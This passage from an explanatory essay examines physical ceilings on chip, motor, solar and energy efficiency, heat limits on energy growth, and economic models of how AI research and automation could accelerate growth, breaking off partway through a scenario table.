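These savings mostly apply to AI. A better way to train a language model doesn't reduce the computation needed for a weather forecast. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that AI software could become about a trillion times more efficient. It compares the computation used to train a future model with what a human brain does over a lifetime of learning, then adds a guess about how far the brain falls short of the best possible learner. Both steps are too speculative to support a particular number, but a tenfold gain is far smaller than the estimate.

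### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. The physicist Rolf Landauer derived it in 1961 from the second law of thermodynamics, which says that total entropy, a measure of disorder, can't decrease. A system that could be in any of W equally likely states has entropy

S = k ln W,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A bit of memory that could hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before. Only one state is then possible, and the entropy is zero. The surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the memory lost, and they gain it as heat. Heat Q raises the entropy of surroundings at temperature T by Q/T, so

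Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, or 27 degrees Celsius, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is kT without the ln 2, but this error barely affects their results.) A colder chip would need less energy per bit, but even an ideal refrigerator would use all the energy saved.

One joule is therefore enough to erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Forethought assumes that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, mainly because two numbers go in and only one comes out. At most, then, one joule could power roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Rubin performs 8 to 10 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, so it uses three to four million times the minimum energy.

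No practical conventional chip could get close to that ceiling, because random thermal motion would keep flipping its switches. The chance of an error is roughly e^(−E/kT) for a switch that uses energy E. A chip with 100 billion transistors that each switch a billion times a second performs 10²⁰ switching operations a second. To limit errors to about one a second, E must be about 46 kT, or 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is 66 times the Landauer limit. Moving data along wires takes still more energy.

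### How much room is left in standard chips?

Ho and colleagues estimated a more realistic ceiling by adding the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

E = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × V²).

They started with the smallest circuit that can multiply two 4-bit numbers, which has about 300 transistors. Typically only a tenth of them switch at any moment, so an operation takes at least 30 switches. Real chips also need circuits to control the calculation, so the upper end of the range is 3,000 switches. They allowed 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch and 0.1 to 0.6 volts, then drew random values from all the ranges thousands of times.

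Their central estimate of the limit was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assumed that energy rises with the square of the precision, which gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule at 16 bits. The leading chip of the time, NVIDIA's H100, performed 1.4 × 10¹², so they saw even odds that efficiency would stop improving before it rose another 207-fold. In a summary of the work, Ho and colleagues give a range of 50-fold to 1,000-fold.

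Chipmakers have since used little of that room. NVIDIA's Rubin performs about 1.7 to 2.2 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, depending on its power setting, which is only 1.2 to 1.6 times as many as the H100 from 2022. That leaves room for a further improvement of 130 to 170 times. At 4 bits, Rubin performs 1.5 to 1.9 × 10¹³ operations per joule, which leaves room for an improvement of 240 to 310 times. NVIDIA could have made Rubin better at 16-bit work, but most of the recent progress came from using less precise numbers.

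The voltage is the weakest part of the estimate. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the range Ho and colleagues chose is about 0.25 volts. If practical chips need 0.5 volts, the wires use four times as much energy as at 0.25 volts, and the remaining possible improvement shrinks to roughly a third of these figures. That would still leave room for a tenfold gain.

How long a tenfold gain in energy efficiency would take depends on which trend continues. *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the recent improvement at roughly 40 percent a year, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found 34 percent for whole systems. At 34 percent, a tenfold gain takes about eight years. But both trends include gains from the shift to lower-precision arithmetic. TSMC promises that its A14 process, due in 2028, will use up to 30 percent less power than the process it introduced in 2025, a gain of about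 13 percent a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes 19 years.

Reversible computing could go beyond the Landauer limit. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs, so it never has to erase a bit. It also moves charge slowly enough to return most of the energy to the power supply. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) presents this approach as a possible way forward because ordinary logic is fast approaching its practical limits. Because reversible circuits must run slowly, doing the same work in the same time would take many more of them, and the chip would need a complete redesign.

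### Machines with little room left

No machine can put out more energy than it takes in. A large electric motor already turns more than 90 percent of its electricity into motion, so a perfect one would do at most 11 percent more work. The best pumps are about as efficient, and power grids deliver over 90 percent of the electricity that generators put into them.

Solar panels can improve more, but not tenfold. New ones convert a little over 20 percent of sunlight into electricity. A cell made from a single material can't exceed about 33 percent, because light with less energy than the material's band gap passes through and any energy above the gap turns into heat. The best cells with several layers, each suited to a different part of the spectrum, have passed 40 percent. Even infinitely many layers under concentrated sunlight could not exceed about 87 percent, four times the efficiency of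 new panels.

Airliners have more room to get faster. They cruise at about 900 kilometres an hour because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Concorde flew more than twice as fast but used far more fuel per passenger. The natural upper limit for travel around the Earth is the speed of low orbit, 28,000 kilometres an hour, because anything faster would climb to a higher path. A tenfold gain is therefore physically possible, but total travel time would fall by less than tenfold. If a flight takes six hours and the airports another three, flying ten times faster cuts the whole trip from nine hours to 3.6.

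The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, uses ceilings like these to argue that a dramatic acceleration of growth is unlikely. Information technology has driven much of recent growth, mainly through Moore's law, which is coming to an end. The combined performance of the 500 fastest supercomputers fell below its earlier trend after about 2013. Better software might replace Moore's law as a source of growth, but Vinding thinks software improvements have largely depended on better hardware. Motors, pumps and solar cells have already reached a large share of their maximum efficiency, which leaves fewer technologies that could improve a hundredfold and raise growth in the rest of the economy.

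Vinding also thought that the rapid growth of the largest AI training runs had stopped after 2018, which has turned out to be wrong. The power used by leading AI supercomputers doubled every year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Combined with a 1.34-fold annual gain in efficiency, this implies that performance grew about 2.7-fold a year. Most of that growth came from building larger machines. The leading system in March 2025 drew about 300 megawatts. If that doubled every year, within 14 years a single system would need as much electricity as the whole world now generates.

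### Why low ceilings need not stop growth

A machine's efficiency is often a poor guide to how much energy a task requires. An electric heater turns all of its electricity into heat and can't improve. A heat pump warms the same room with about a quarter of the electricity, because it moves heat in from outside instead of making it. The most heat it could deliver per unit of electricity is

T_inside / (T_inside − T_outside),

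with temperatures in kelvin. For a room at 20 degrees Celsius and outside air at 10, this is 293 / 10, or about 29, while a typical heat pump delivers about four. Part of that gap is hard to close, because radiators have to be hotter than the room. With water at 40 degrees in the radiators the ceiling falls to about 10. But very good insulation can cut the need for heat by up to 90 percent, so a tenfold gain is possible without a better heater. Similarly, a pump at 90 percent efficiency can hardly improve, but doubling the width of a pipe reduces friction losses about 30-fold for the same flow.

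Some chemical production has much more room to improve than the rest. The best ammonia plants use about 28 gigajoules per tonne, and the minimum with natural gas as the raw material is about 20, so fertiliser production has little room to improve. Drug companies typically produce 25 to 100 kilograms of waste for each kilogram of medicine, because they build complicated molecules in many steps and lose material at each one. Farming is even further from its limit. A typical field turns about 0.1 percent of the year's sunlight into food, while photosynthesis could in theory store about 5 percent in plants, perhaps half of it edible. When a mine crushes rock, only about 1 percent of the energy goes into breaking it apart.

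Machines can also become cheaper without becoming more efficient. Solar panels have roughly doubled in efficiency since the 1970s, while their price per watt has fallen by more than 99 percent. An efficiency ceiling of 33 or even 87 percent does not determine how cheaply a factory can make a panel.

Finally, adding machines can raise output even if each machine becomes no more efficient, since ten motors do ten times the work of one. Efficiency ceilings limit only output per unit of energy, and the world has enough energy for a tenfold gain in output at today's efficiency. But with α at one third in the growth-accounting formula, ten times as much capital raises output only 2.2-fold if labour and technology stay the same. A tenfold gain from more machines would also require ten times the labour, or machines that could do the workers' jobs.

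The table compares present performance with physical ceilings. The ceiling for standard chips is Ho and colleagues' central estimate, which is less certain than a law of nature.

| Technology | Today | Ceiling | Factor left | Tenfold gain possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chips, 16-bit operations per joule | 1.7–2.2 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 130–170 | Yes |
| Standard chips, 4-bit operations per joule | 1.5–1.9 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 240–310 | Yes |
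| Any chip that erases bits, 8-bit operations per joule | 0.8–1 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3–4 million | Yes |
| Large electric motors | Over 90% | 100% | 1.1 | No |
| Power grids | Over 90% | 100% | 1.1 | No |
| Solar panels, one material | About 21% | 33% | 1.6 | No |
| Solar panels, many layers | About 21% | 87% | 4 | No |
| Ammonia, gigajoules per tonne | 28 | 20 | 1.4 | No |
| Heat pumps, 10 °C difference | 4 | 29 | 7 | Only with better insulation |
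| Crops, sunlight turned into food | 0.1% | 2.5% | 25 | Yes |
| Rock crushing | 1% | 100% | 100 | Yes, in principle |
| Airliner speed, km per hour | 900 | 28,000 | 31 | Yes, at very high cost |

Progress can be slow even where there is room to improve. At their past pace of 1.5 percent a year, American crop yields would take about 155 years to rise tenfold.

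## How long can growth continue after the next tenfold gain?

Steady growth multiplies output by ten at regular intervals, while a physical limit stays fixed. If the limit is N times today's output, growth reaches it after log₁₀ N tenfold gains, so a limit of a million times today's output allows only six. At 3 percent a year, each gain takes about 78 years and all six take about 470. Raising the limit tenfold would add only another 78 years.

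Deuterium, the fusion fuel in seawater, would last 2.5 billion years if energy use rose to ten times today's level and then stopped growing. If energy use instead kept growing by 3 percent a year from today's level, the deuterium would last about 680 years, according to the formula Nachtrieb and Smith use for total consumption.

### More economies than atoms

Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, applied the same reasoning to world output. Growth of 2 percent a year for 8,200 years would multiply output by about 3×10⁷⁰, or 70 tenfold gains. The Milky Way probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms. Karnofsky divided a high estimate of its mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest atom, which gives 5.4×10⁶⁹. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. People could not fetch more atoms from other galaxies, because even light would cross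 only a small part of our own in that time.

Faster growth would reach this limit sooner. Karnofsky calculates that the economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for about 20 years.

Growth of 2 percent a year therefore can't last as long as people have already been farming. Karnofsky concludes that growth will eventually fade out, speed up until it hits its limits, or end in a catastrophe. We can't tell from the number of atoms which of these will happen, or when. A century of 2 percent growth would use up less than one of the 70 tenfold gains.

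Growth could also fade too slowly for anyone to notice within a lifetime. Suppose the growth rate starts at 2 percent and halves every 350 years. After a century it would still be about 1.6 percent, yet output would never exceed about 22,000 times today's level. Karnofsky thinks an acceleration is more likely than a gradual slowdown, mainly because growth has sped up over the long run of history.

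### How many tenfold gains in energy use are left?

Energy sets much closer limits. Nachtrieb and Smith assume that energy use D grows at a constant rate r. The time until it reaches a limit M is then

t = k / r, with k = ln(M / D).

Dividing k by ln 10, or 2.3, gives the number of tenfold gains. If energy use grows to match all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, k is about 9.1, which is 3.9 tenfold gains. If it grows until its waste heat brings the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, k is about 10, which is 4.3 gains. Either way, energy use can grow tenfold roughly four times, including the next tenfold gain. The surface would reach the boiling point in about 330 years if energy use grew by 3 percent a year, and in 67 years at 15 percent.

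The planet would become unlivable long before it was hot enough to boil water. Balbi and Lingam collect stricter limits. In one set of ecological models, rapid warming of about 6 degrees Celsius was enough to cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. Warming of 12 degrees could make large areas too hot for people and most other mammals to live in. At an average surface temperature of around 57 degrees, so much water vapour would rise into the upper atmosphere that the Earth could gradually lose its oceans.

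The table uses Balbi and Lingam's warming formula to calculate the energy use that would cause each of these, assuming all the energy comes from sources that add their full heat to the Earth, such as fusion. The first row instead uses the estimate with climate feedbacks. These feedbacks would bring the next three limits closer too.

| Limit | Energy use (today = 1) | Tenfold gains | Years at 3% | Years at 15% |
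|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 °C of warming, with feedbacks | 100 | 2.0 | 154 | 31 |
| 6 °C of warming, without feedbacks | 510 | 2.7 | 208 | 42 |
| 12 °C of warming, without feedbacks | 1,050 | 3.0 | 232 | 46 |
| Surface at 57 °C, without feedbacks | 4,300 | 3.6 | 279 | 56 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 8,600 | 3.9 | 302 | 60 |
| Surface at 100 °C | 22,000 | 4.3 | 333 | 67 |
| Entire output of the Sun | 19 trillion | 13.3 | 1,020 | 204 |

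Nachtrieb and Smith's figure for boiling is also somewhat too high. It implies a starting temperature of about 255 kelvin, which would be the Earth's average without greenhouse gases. From the actual average of 288 kelvin, boiling takes about 10,800 times today's energy use, or just over four tenfold gains.

If people won't accept more than 3 degrees of warming from waste heat, only one tenfold gain in energy use remains after the next. Even perfect solar panels, which would add about 0.3 units of heat for each unit of electricity, would postpone any of the heat limits by only about 40 years at 3 percent growth. Slower growth helps more, because halving the growth rate doubles the time left.

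The 15 percent growth rate is harder to defend than the limits. It is the rate at which data centres' electricity use has grown over the past five years. Nachtrieb and Smith attribute this use to AI, although data centres do plenty of other work. In 2024 data centres used 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, or about 0.3 percent of all its energy. The 67-year figure assumes that the energy used by cars, steelworks and home heating will also start growing by 15 percent a year. If only data centres grew at that rate, they would take about 40 years to match today's total energy use, and the oceans would boil after about 106 years.

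Nachtrieb and Smith simulate the two separately, with AI's energy use growing by 15 percent a year and everything else by 2 percent. In that simulation, solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100. They also list reasons AI's growth might slow well before then, including higher electricity prices, more efficient computers and a shortage of new text for training models. AI's fast growth from a starting point of 0.3 percent of energy use is weak evidence about how total energy use will change over a century.

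But a general economic boom could raise energy use just as quickly. If output grew by 30 percent a year and energy use kept pace, waste heat would warm the planet by 3 degrees in about 18 years. Explosive growth on Earth would have to be brief unless the energy used per unit of output fell substantially.

Moving industry into space would postpone these dates. Capturing the Sun's entire output would allow about 1,000 years of growth at 3 percent, or 200 at 15 percent. After that, the speed of light would set the limit. The energy available from nearby stars grows with the cube of the distance people have reached, so for energy use to grow by 3 percent a year, that distance must grow by 1 percent a year. At 100 light-years, people would have to travel outward at the speed of light to keep up, so 3 percent growth could not continue. By Nachtrieb and Smith's formula, this would happen about 1,340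 years from now.

Nobody knows when such an expansion could begin. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but hardly anyone has estimated how difficult it would be to build a Dyson sphere, a vast array of solar collectors around the Sun.

### Can output grow without more energy?

Energy intensity links economic growth to growth in energy use:

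growth of output ≈ growth of energy use + rate at which energy intensity falls.

According to the physicist Tom Murphy (2022) in *Limits to economic growth*, world energy use grows roughly 2 percent a year over the long run and the energy used per unit of output falls roughly 1 percent a year, so output grows roughly 3 percent a year.

Energy intensity has fallen unevenly in recent years. According to the IEA's *State of Energy Policy 2026* (2026), the world uses about 30 percent less energy per unit of output than in 2000, an average fall of 1.4 percent a year. Other IEA figures show a fall of around 2 percent a year in 2010–2019 and only 1.3 percent a year since 2019. In *Global progress on energy efficiency picks up in 2025* (2025), the agency put the improvement at 1 percent in 2024 and expected 1.8 percent for 2025. The world is far from the 4 percent a year that nearly 200 governments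 agreed in 2023 to aim for by 2030.

If energy use and output kept the relationship they have had since the 1950s, the two tenfold gains in energy use that lead to 3 degrees of warming would support about three tenfold gains in output. Those gains in output would take about 340 years at 2 percent growth, 230 at 3 percent and 26 at 30 percent.

To grow for longer than that, the economy would eventually have to hold its energy use flat and get all further growth from falling energy intensity. Murphy doubts that intensity can fall for ever. Many machines are already close to their maximum efficiency, and even LED lamps, which are about ten times as efficient as filament bulbs, could improve only threefold more. Some of the fall in individual countries also comes from importing goods they used to make, which moves the energy use abroad. Murphy cites a study that found this accounted for a large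 part of Switzerland's apparent progress.

A comparison between countries supports the same doubt. *Economic Growth Limits*, an adapted chapter from Murphy's textbook, finds that the United States has about 30 times India's income per person but still about half its energy intensity. No rich country has shown it can run on a quarter of the energy per dollar typical of developed countries. We can't infer from today's countries what future technology will allow, but getting richer has not been enough so far to bring energy intensity close to zero.

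### Must physical goods keep their price?

Murphy first made his main argument, which concerns spending, in *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), a post on his blog Do the Math. He supposes that energy and material supplies have stopped growing and that half of all spending goes on physical goods such as food, fuel and manufactured products. The economy keeps growing by 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold per century, entirely through services and other activities that need no extra resources. Physical goods then make up 5 percent of spending after one century and 0.5 percent after two. In the textbook version, a person who now works 1,000 hours a year to pay for these goods would need to work six minutes a year after four centuries.

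Murphy considers this absurd. People can't live without food and energy, and the supply is limited, so their price can't fall towards nothing. If it did, one rich person could buy the entire supply and raise the price. Physical goods must therefore keep some minimum share of spending, and once they fall to that share, Murphy argues, the rest of the economy can't grow either. The textbook's guess for that minimum is 10 percent. If the share starts at 50 percent, the economy could grow only fivefold after its use of resources levelled off, which would take about 70 years at 2.3 percent growth a year.

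The economist Noah Smith replied on the blog Noahpinion that air is also essential and limited, yet it is free and nobody tries to buy it all. Anyone who tried would drive up the price until they had to stop, and would probably lose money when they sold. This is a good argument against the idea that one buyer could corner the market, but air is a poor comparison for energy. There is far more air than people can breathe, so one person's use doesn't limit anyone else's. In Murphy's economy, energy used to heat a house can't also run a factory, and energy would have a price.

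Growth can still continue when physical goods have a positive price. In Murphy's example, spending on physical goods after a century is 5 percent of an income ten times larger, the same amount as before. The goods still cost money, but people are richer. Individual essentials can also fall well below 10 percent of output, as American farming has, although farm products became cheap while their supply was expanding.

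Even if physical goods kept a fixed share of spending, output could still grow. Suppose physical goods stay at 10 percent of spending and their quantity never changes, while everything else grows by 2.2 percent a year. Weighted by shares of spending, real GDP growth is then 0.9 × 2.2, or about 2 percent a year. Growth would stop only if other goods and services stopped improving, or if people spent a growing share of their income competing for the fixed supply of physical goods, until those goods made up almost all spending.

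Economists therefore mostly emphasize better quality and new products. A better medicine or film adds to real GDP even if it takes no more energy to make than the old one. Smith gives the example of people living in a computer simulation, whose standard of living could keep rising as they invented new virtual goods. Growth would continue even if a few people refused to join. Murphy accepts that innovation and improvements in quality could continue after what he calls quantitative growth ends. As Smith notes, economists count such improvements as growth, so part of the disagreement is about what "growth" means.

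Smith also expects growth to end eventually, perhaps because people will learn to change their desires until they are satisfied with what they have. But he objects that Murphy attacks a claim economists don't make. When economists speak of "long-term" growth, they usually mean a few decades, and no sensible economist bases a forecast on what will happen in 400 years.

### Could quality improve for ever?

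Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, tests the argument from quality with deliberately generous assumptions. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy becomes a person living a "perfect year" in which every second is that good. Growth of 2 percent a year would reach this total value in about 9,150 years. (Karnofsky counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this brings the date forward by only a little over a century.) After another 1,200 years at that rate, each of those people would need a year about 20 billion times better than the perfect one.

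Karnofsky concedes that this doesn't prove permanent growth impossible, since people might discover experiences they value more than anything we can imagine. But 2 percent growth is only about two centuries old, so there is little reason to expect it to last another hundred centuries. Karnofsky also thinks anyone who understood how to create that much value would do so quickly, instead of improving by 2 percent a year for thousands of years.

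This convincingly answers the claim that quality can improve for ever, but it leaves plenty of room for the next few tenfold gains. Without more energy, the pace of those gains would depend on how fast energy intensity falls. If energy use levelled off after the next tenfold gain in output and intensity kept falling by 1.3 percent a year, as it has since 2019, the following tenfold gain would take about 176 years. If intensity fell by 2 percent a year, as it did in the 2010s, it would take about 114 years.

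## How could AI research make growth much faster?

Physics leaves room for another tenfold gain in world output, but at 2 percent a year it would take 116 years. Growth is this slow largely because it depends on people. Researchers take decades to raise and train, and extra machines add little to output without extra workers to run them. Companies can make computers and robots much faster than populations grow, so AI that did the work of researchers and other workers could speed up growth both by improving technology and by using machines to build more machines.

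### A larger economy can buy more researchers

In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy (2026) explains the first mechanism with a simplified version of a 2019 model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. It measures technology by how much energy a civilisation can use, and each step up is a tenfold gain. At first, people do all the inventing. The population doubles every century and each step takes twice as much work as the last, so civilisation climbs one step per century. If the population stopped growing, each step would take twice as long as the one before.

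Clancy then replaces the human inventors with robots. A richer economy can build more robots, whereas people in rich countries don't have more children when output rises. Clancy assumes that each step lets the economy build ten times as many robots. The next step takes twice the work but has ten times as many inventors, so it takes a fifth of the time.

| Step | Work needed (first step = 1) | Inventors (first step = 1) | Years |
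|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Second | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Third | 4 | 100 | 4 |
| Fourth | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8 |

All later steps together would take about ten weeks, however many there were. Clancy calls the assumptions "simple and unrealistic", and light alone needs about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so no real economy could follow this path for long. But the rule behind the example is general:

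time for the next step / time for the last step = increase in difficulty / increase in researchers.

Growth speeds up if the number of researchers rises faster than the difficulty of research, and slows down if it rises more slowly.

Estimates for the American economy imply a much larger rise in difficulty than Clancy's twofold. With β at 3.1 in the semi-endogenous model, a tenfold gain in output per worker requires about 117 times all the research done so far. If ten times the output pays for ten times the researchers, the next tenfold gain takes about twelve times as long as the last. On this estimate, a larger economy buying more AI researchers would not be enough to cause runaway growth. AI researchers would also have to get cheaper or better, or machines would have to replace workers in the rest of the economy too.

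### How much research would 10 percent growth in technology take?

In the same model, research effort has to grow β times as fast as technology. For TFP to grow by 10 percent a year, research effort must therefore grow by about 31 percent a year, doubling roughly every two and a quarter years. In the past, research effort grew by about 4 percent a year.

Research effort would also have to start from a much higher level. At any given moment, the rate of progress is proportional to the amount of research, so raising TFP growth from today's rate of about 1 percent to 10 percent would immediately take ten times as much research. After a decade at 10 percent, maintaining that rate would take about 190 times today's effort. The world now has just under 10 million full-time researchers, so that would be the equivalent of nearly two billion.

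Only AI could supply that many researchers. Suppose AI does all research, people still do all other work, and the research budget stays a fixed share of output. With α at one third, output eventually grows 1.5 times as fast as TFP, so TFP growth of 10 percent a year would raise the research budget by 15 percent a year. The other 16 percentage points of growth in research effort would have to come from AI researchers getting cheaper or better.

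AI research could make growth much faster, because the performance per dollar of AI chips rose by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. But growth would take time to build up. If AI researchers improved by 16 percent a year and at first did only as much research as people do now, TFP growth would take about 14 years to reach 5 percent and 27 years to reach 9 percent. All of this assumes AI can do every part of research, including laboratory experiments. If people still had to do some essential parts, the gains could be far smaller.

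### Could AI research speed itself up?

AI systems that do research might improve much faster than 16 percent a year if they worked on AI software. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether this progress would keep accelerating even if the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed.

For AI research to make growth much faster, AI systems need to improve in both efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research a system does with a given amount of computing, on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Neither improvement is enough alone, because without greater capability the remaining human tasks eventually limit the pace of research, and without greater efficiency the same chips have to cover more tasks.

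Tadepalli calculates a "return" for efficiency and another for capability. The return for efficiency is how many times the supply of AI research doubles when total research effort doubles. The return for capability is the same measure for the most research that people and AI could do together with unlimited computing. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above one. If a return is below one, each doubling of effort produces too little to double effort again.

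The return on efficiency comes from published estimates of how fast the computation needed for fixed tasks is falling. The return on capability comes from tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and the length of task that leading systems complete in half of their attempts has doubled every four to seven months. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95 percent range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both conditions hold at these central estimates, though efficiency only just passes.

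When Tadepalli drew random values for the uncertain inputs, progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of the simulations. The result depended mostly on how fast efficiency improved. Progress kept accelerating in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out researchers' need for computing to run experiments, which could slow progress further.

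Even if this loop worked, it would directly produce better AI software. To raise GDP, AI would still have to improve other technologies, where β is much higher, or take over production.

### Machines that build machines

The second mechanism works even if technology stands still. When people have to operate the machines, ten times the capital raises output only 2.2-fold. But if machines do all the work, including building and running other machines, ten times as many can produce ten times as much. Capital then grows at the rate

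s × Y/K − δ,

where s is the share of output that people reinvest, Y/K is the yearly output per unit of capital, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Output grows at the same rate.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses standard values for the United States, with capital worth about 3.5 times annual output and 5 percent of it wearing out each year. The table applies the formula to those values. The last column assumes that each unit of capital produces twice as much, for example because factories run day and night.

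| Share of output reinvested | Growth with today's output per unit of capital | Growth with twice the output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2% a year (doubling in 33 years) | 9% (8 years) |
| 50% | 9% (8 years) | 24% (3.3 years) |
| 100% | 24% (3.3 years) | 52% (1.7 years) |

Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee explosive growth. With an ordinary rate of investment and no change in what capital can produce, the economy would grow by only about 2 percent a year. An economy that mainly built more factories could grow faster than the first column shows, since much of today's capital is housing, which robots don't need. But it would also have to make the robots and computers that replaced the workers, and machines that run all night may wear out sooner.

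Erdil and Besiroglu get a much faster result from a model that counts AI workers separately. Output depends on labour, with an exponent of 0.7, and on other capital, with an exponent of 0.3. Technology is fixed, but investment can buy both AI workers and other capital. They find that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × 150,000 dollars,

where c is the cost of an AI system that does as much work as one person.

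The estimate of c relies on a guess that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the assumed hardware prices, that much computing costs about 15,000 dollars. The formula then requires a saving rate of about 20 percent, which is normal for Western countries. The economy would double every 2.6 years. Delays of a few years between investing and getting the new AI workers lowered growth only slightly.

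The result depends heavily on c, the cost of an AI worker. Growth in this model is proportional to s × c^(−0.7), so if an AI worker cost 150,000 dollars instead of 15,000, growth would fall from 30 percent to about 6 percent. Estimates of the brain's computing power could easily be off by a factor of ten. The 15,000 dollars also doesn't include a robot body. The model assumes that far less than 30 percent of AI workers wear out each year, but if chips lasted only five years, the economy would have to replace a fifth of its AI workforce every year.

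A bigger problem is that the model needs factories to produce far more with the same equipment. At 15,000 dollars per AI worker, the split of investment that gives the fastest growth leads to about 66 times as many workers per dollar of other capital as in the United States today. With an exponent of 0.7 on labour, each dollar of that capital would have to produce about 19 times as much as it does now. Longer hours, better maintenance and new designs might provide some of that increase, but a steel furnace or chip factory can't produce 19 times as much just because more workers look after it. For physical production, the growth rates in the table are more believable than 30 percent a year at a normal rate of saving.

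Carl Shulman described a faster possibility to 80,000 Hours, in which the machine economy copies all its components every few months. He compares this to living things, some of which reproduce within days. Shulman assumes robots and computers at least as good as muscles and brains, so his estimate applies to technology far more advanced than today's. Biology shows that complex systems can copy themselves quickly, but living things don't need chip factories to make their parts, as a machine economy would.

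Shulman also explains why computers haven't already sped up growth. When a country's population doubles, its output eventually doubles or more, because the new people can do every kind of work. Computers could do only a few kinds, such as arithmetic, and more arithmetic was of little use without more of everything else. In the past, computing power had to double about five times for the computer industry's revenue to double once. Shulman expects each doubling of computing power to at least double revenue as AI learns to do more jobs. Revenue figures could therefore give some warning before economic growth speeds up.

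### Why growth could keep accelerating

Machines that build machines lead to fast but steady growth. If AI also improves technology, each machine produces more, and growth itself can speed up. Erdil and Besiroglu give a condition for this. With β as the measure of how much harder ideas get, and a as the exponent on everything that investment can increase, growth accelerates if

1/β + a > 1.

Suppose output rises by 1 percent and people spend the same shares of it on research and investment as before. The extra research eventually raises technology by 1/β percent, or about 0.32 percent, and the extra investment raises output by some percentage, *a*. If the two add up to more than 1 percent, each round of growth is larger than the last.

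In today's economy a is about one third, because human labour limits what extra capital can do. The sum is 0.65, so each round is smaller than the last and the loop dies out. If machines can do all the work, doubling every input doubles output, so a rises to 1 and the sum to 1.32. Growth would still accelerate if a were as low as 0.69. To prevent that acceleration, land and other inputs that investment can't increase would have to account for about a third of production.

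Even sceptics such as Moll and Imas say "absolutely nothing" in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits. In their view, a textbook model can easily produce explosive growth once capital replaces labour. They object to the assumptions people put into such models, especially about how quickly automation will spread through the economy.

Davidson reaches the same conclusion from history. Around 1880, falling birth rates broke the loop in which a larger population produced more ideas, and growth soon stopped speeding up. AI could restart the loop by taking the place of the extra people. Davidson also finds that many models built to explain the steady growth of the past century predict explosive growth if capital can replace labour. Even without a theory of growth, 120 steady years are too few to rule out another acceleration, because growth has sped up before for reasons that economists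 don't fully understand.

In the largest survey of long-run growth forecasts that Davidson found, economists expected world GDP per person to grow by an average of 2.1 percent a year until 2100. All of them thought it at least 90 percent likely that the average would stay below 5 percent. Davidson gives this survey limited weight. The economists saw growth data for 1900–2000 but nothing about the earlier acceleration or advanced AI, and they rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. Their forecasts may still be right, but we can learn little from them about what would happen if AI replaced most labour.

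Davidson calls explosive growth this century "plausible but far from certain". Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson put the probability at about 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. They give about even odds that both widespread automation and explosive growth will happen by 2100. This is considerably more optimistic than Davidson's estimate, because it also allows for the chance that the necessary AI never arrives. They warn against putting much confidence in their estimate, since it applies economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

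Erdil and Besiroglu also describe how growth could be explosive but temporary. If automation made the economy ten times larger over fifty years, growth would average 4.7 percent a year, compared with 26 percent if it took only ten years. Growth could fall back once the automation was complete.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

The model by Korinek and colleagues shows how such a burst could begin. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published it in September 2026. Anthropic has a commercial interest in AI, although the paper carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily the company's. Korinek's colleagues on the paper include the economist Charles Jones, whose work on ideas is the basis of the semi-endogenous model.

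The model divides the economy into many tasks and covers the years to 2030. AI can do or assist with cognitive work, which includes management, professional, sales and office jobs and employs 62 percent of American workers. It doesn't affect other jobs, such as construction. The gain in TFP is roughly

0.6 × m × d × a,

where 0.6 is the share of income that goes to workers, m is the share of their tasks that AI can affect, d is how often people actually use AI for those tasks, and a is the cost saving each time, measured as a logarithm. (This a is different from the exponent in the condition for acceleration.) The table shows three sets of assumptions for 2030 and some of the results, with costs converted to ordinary percentages.

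| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
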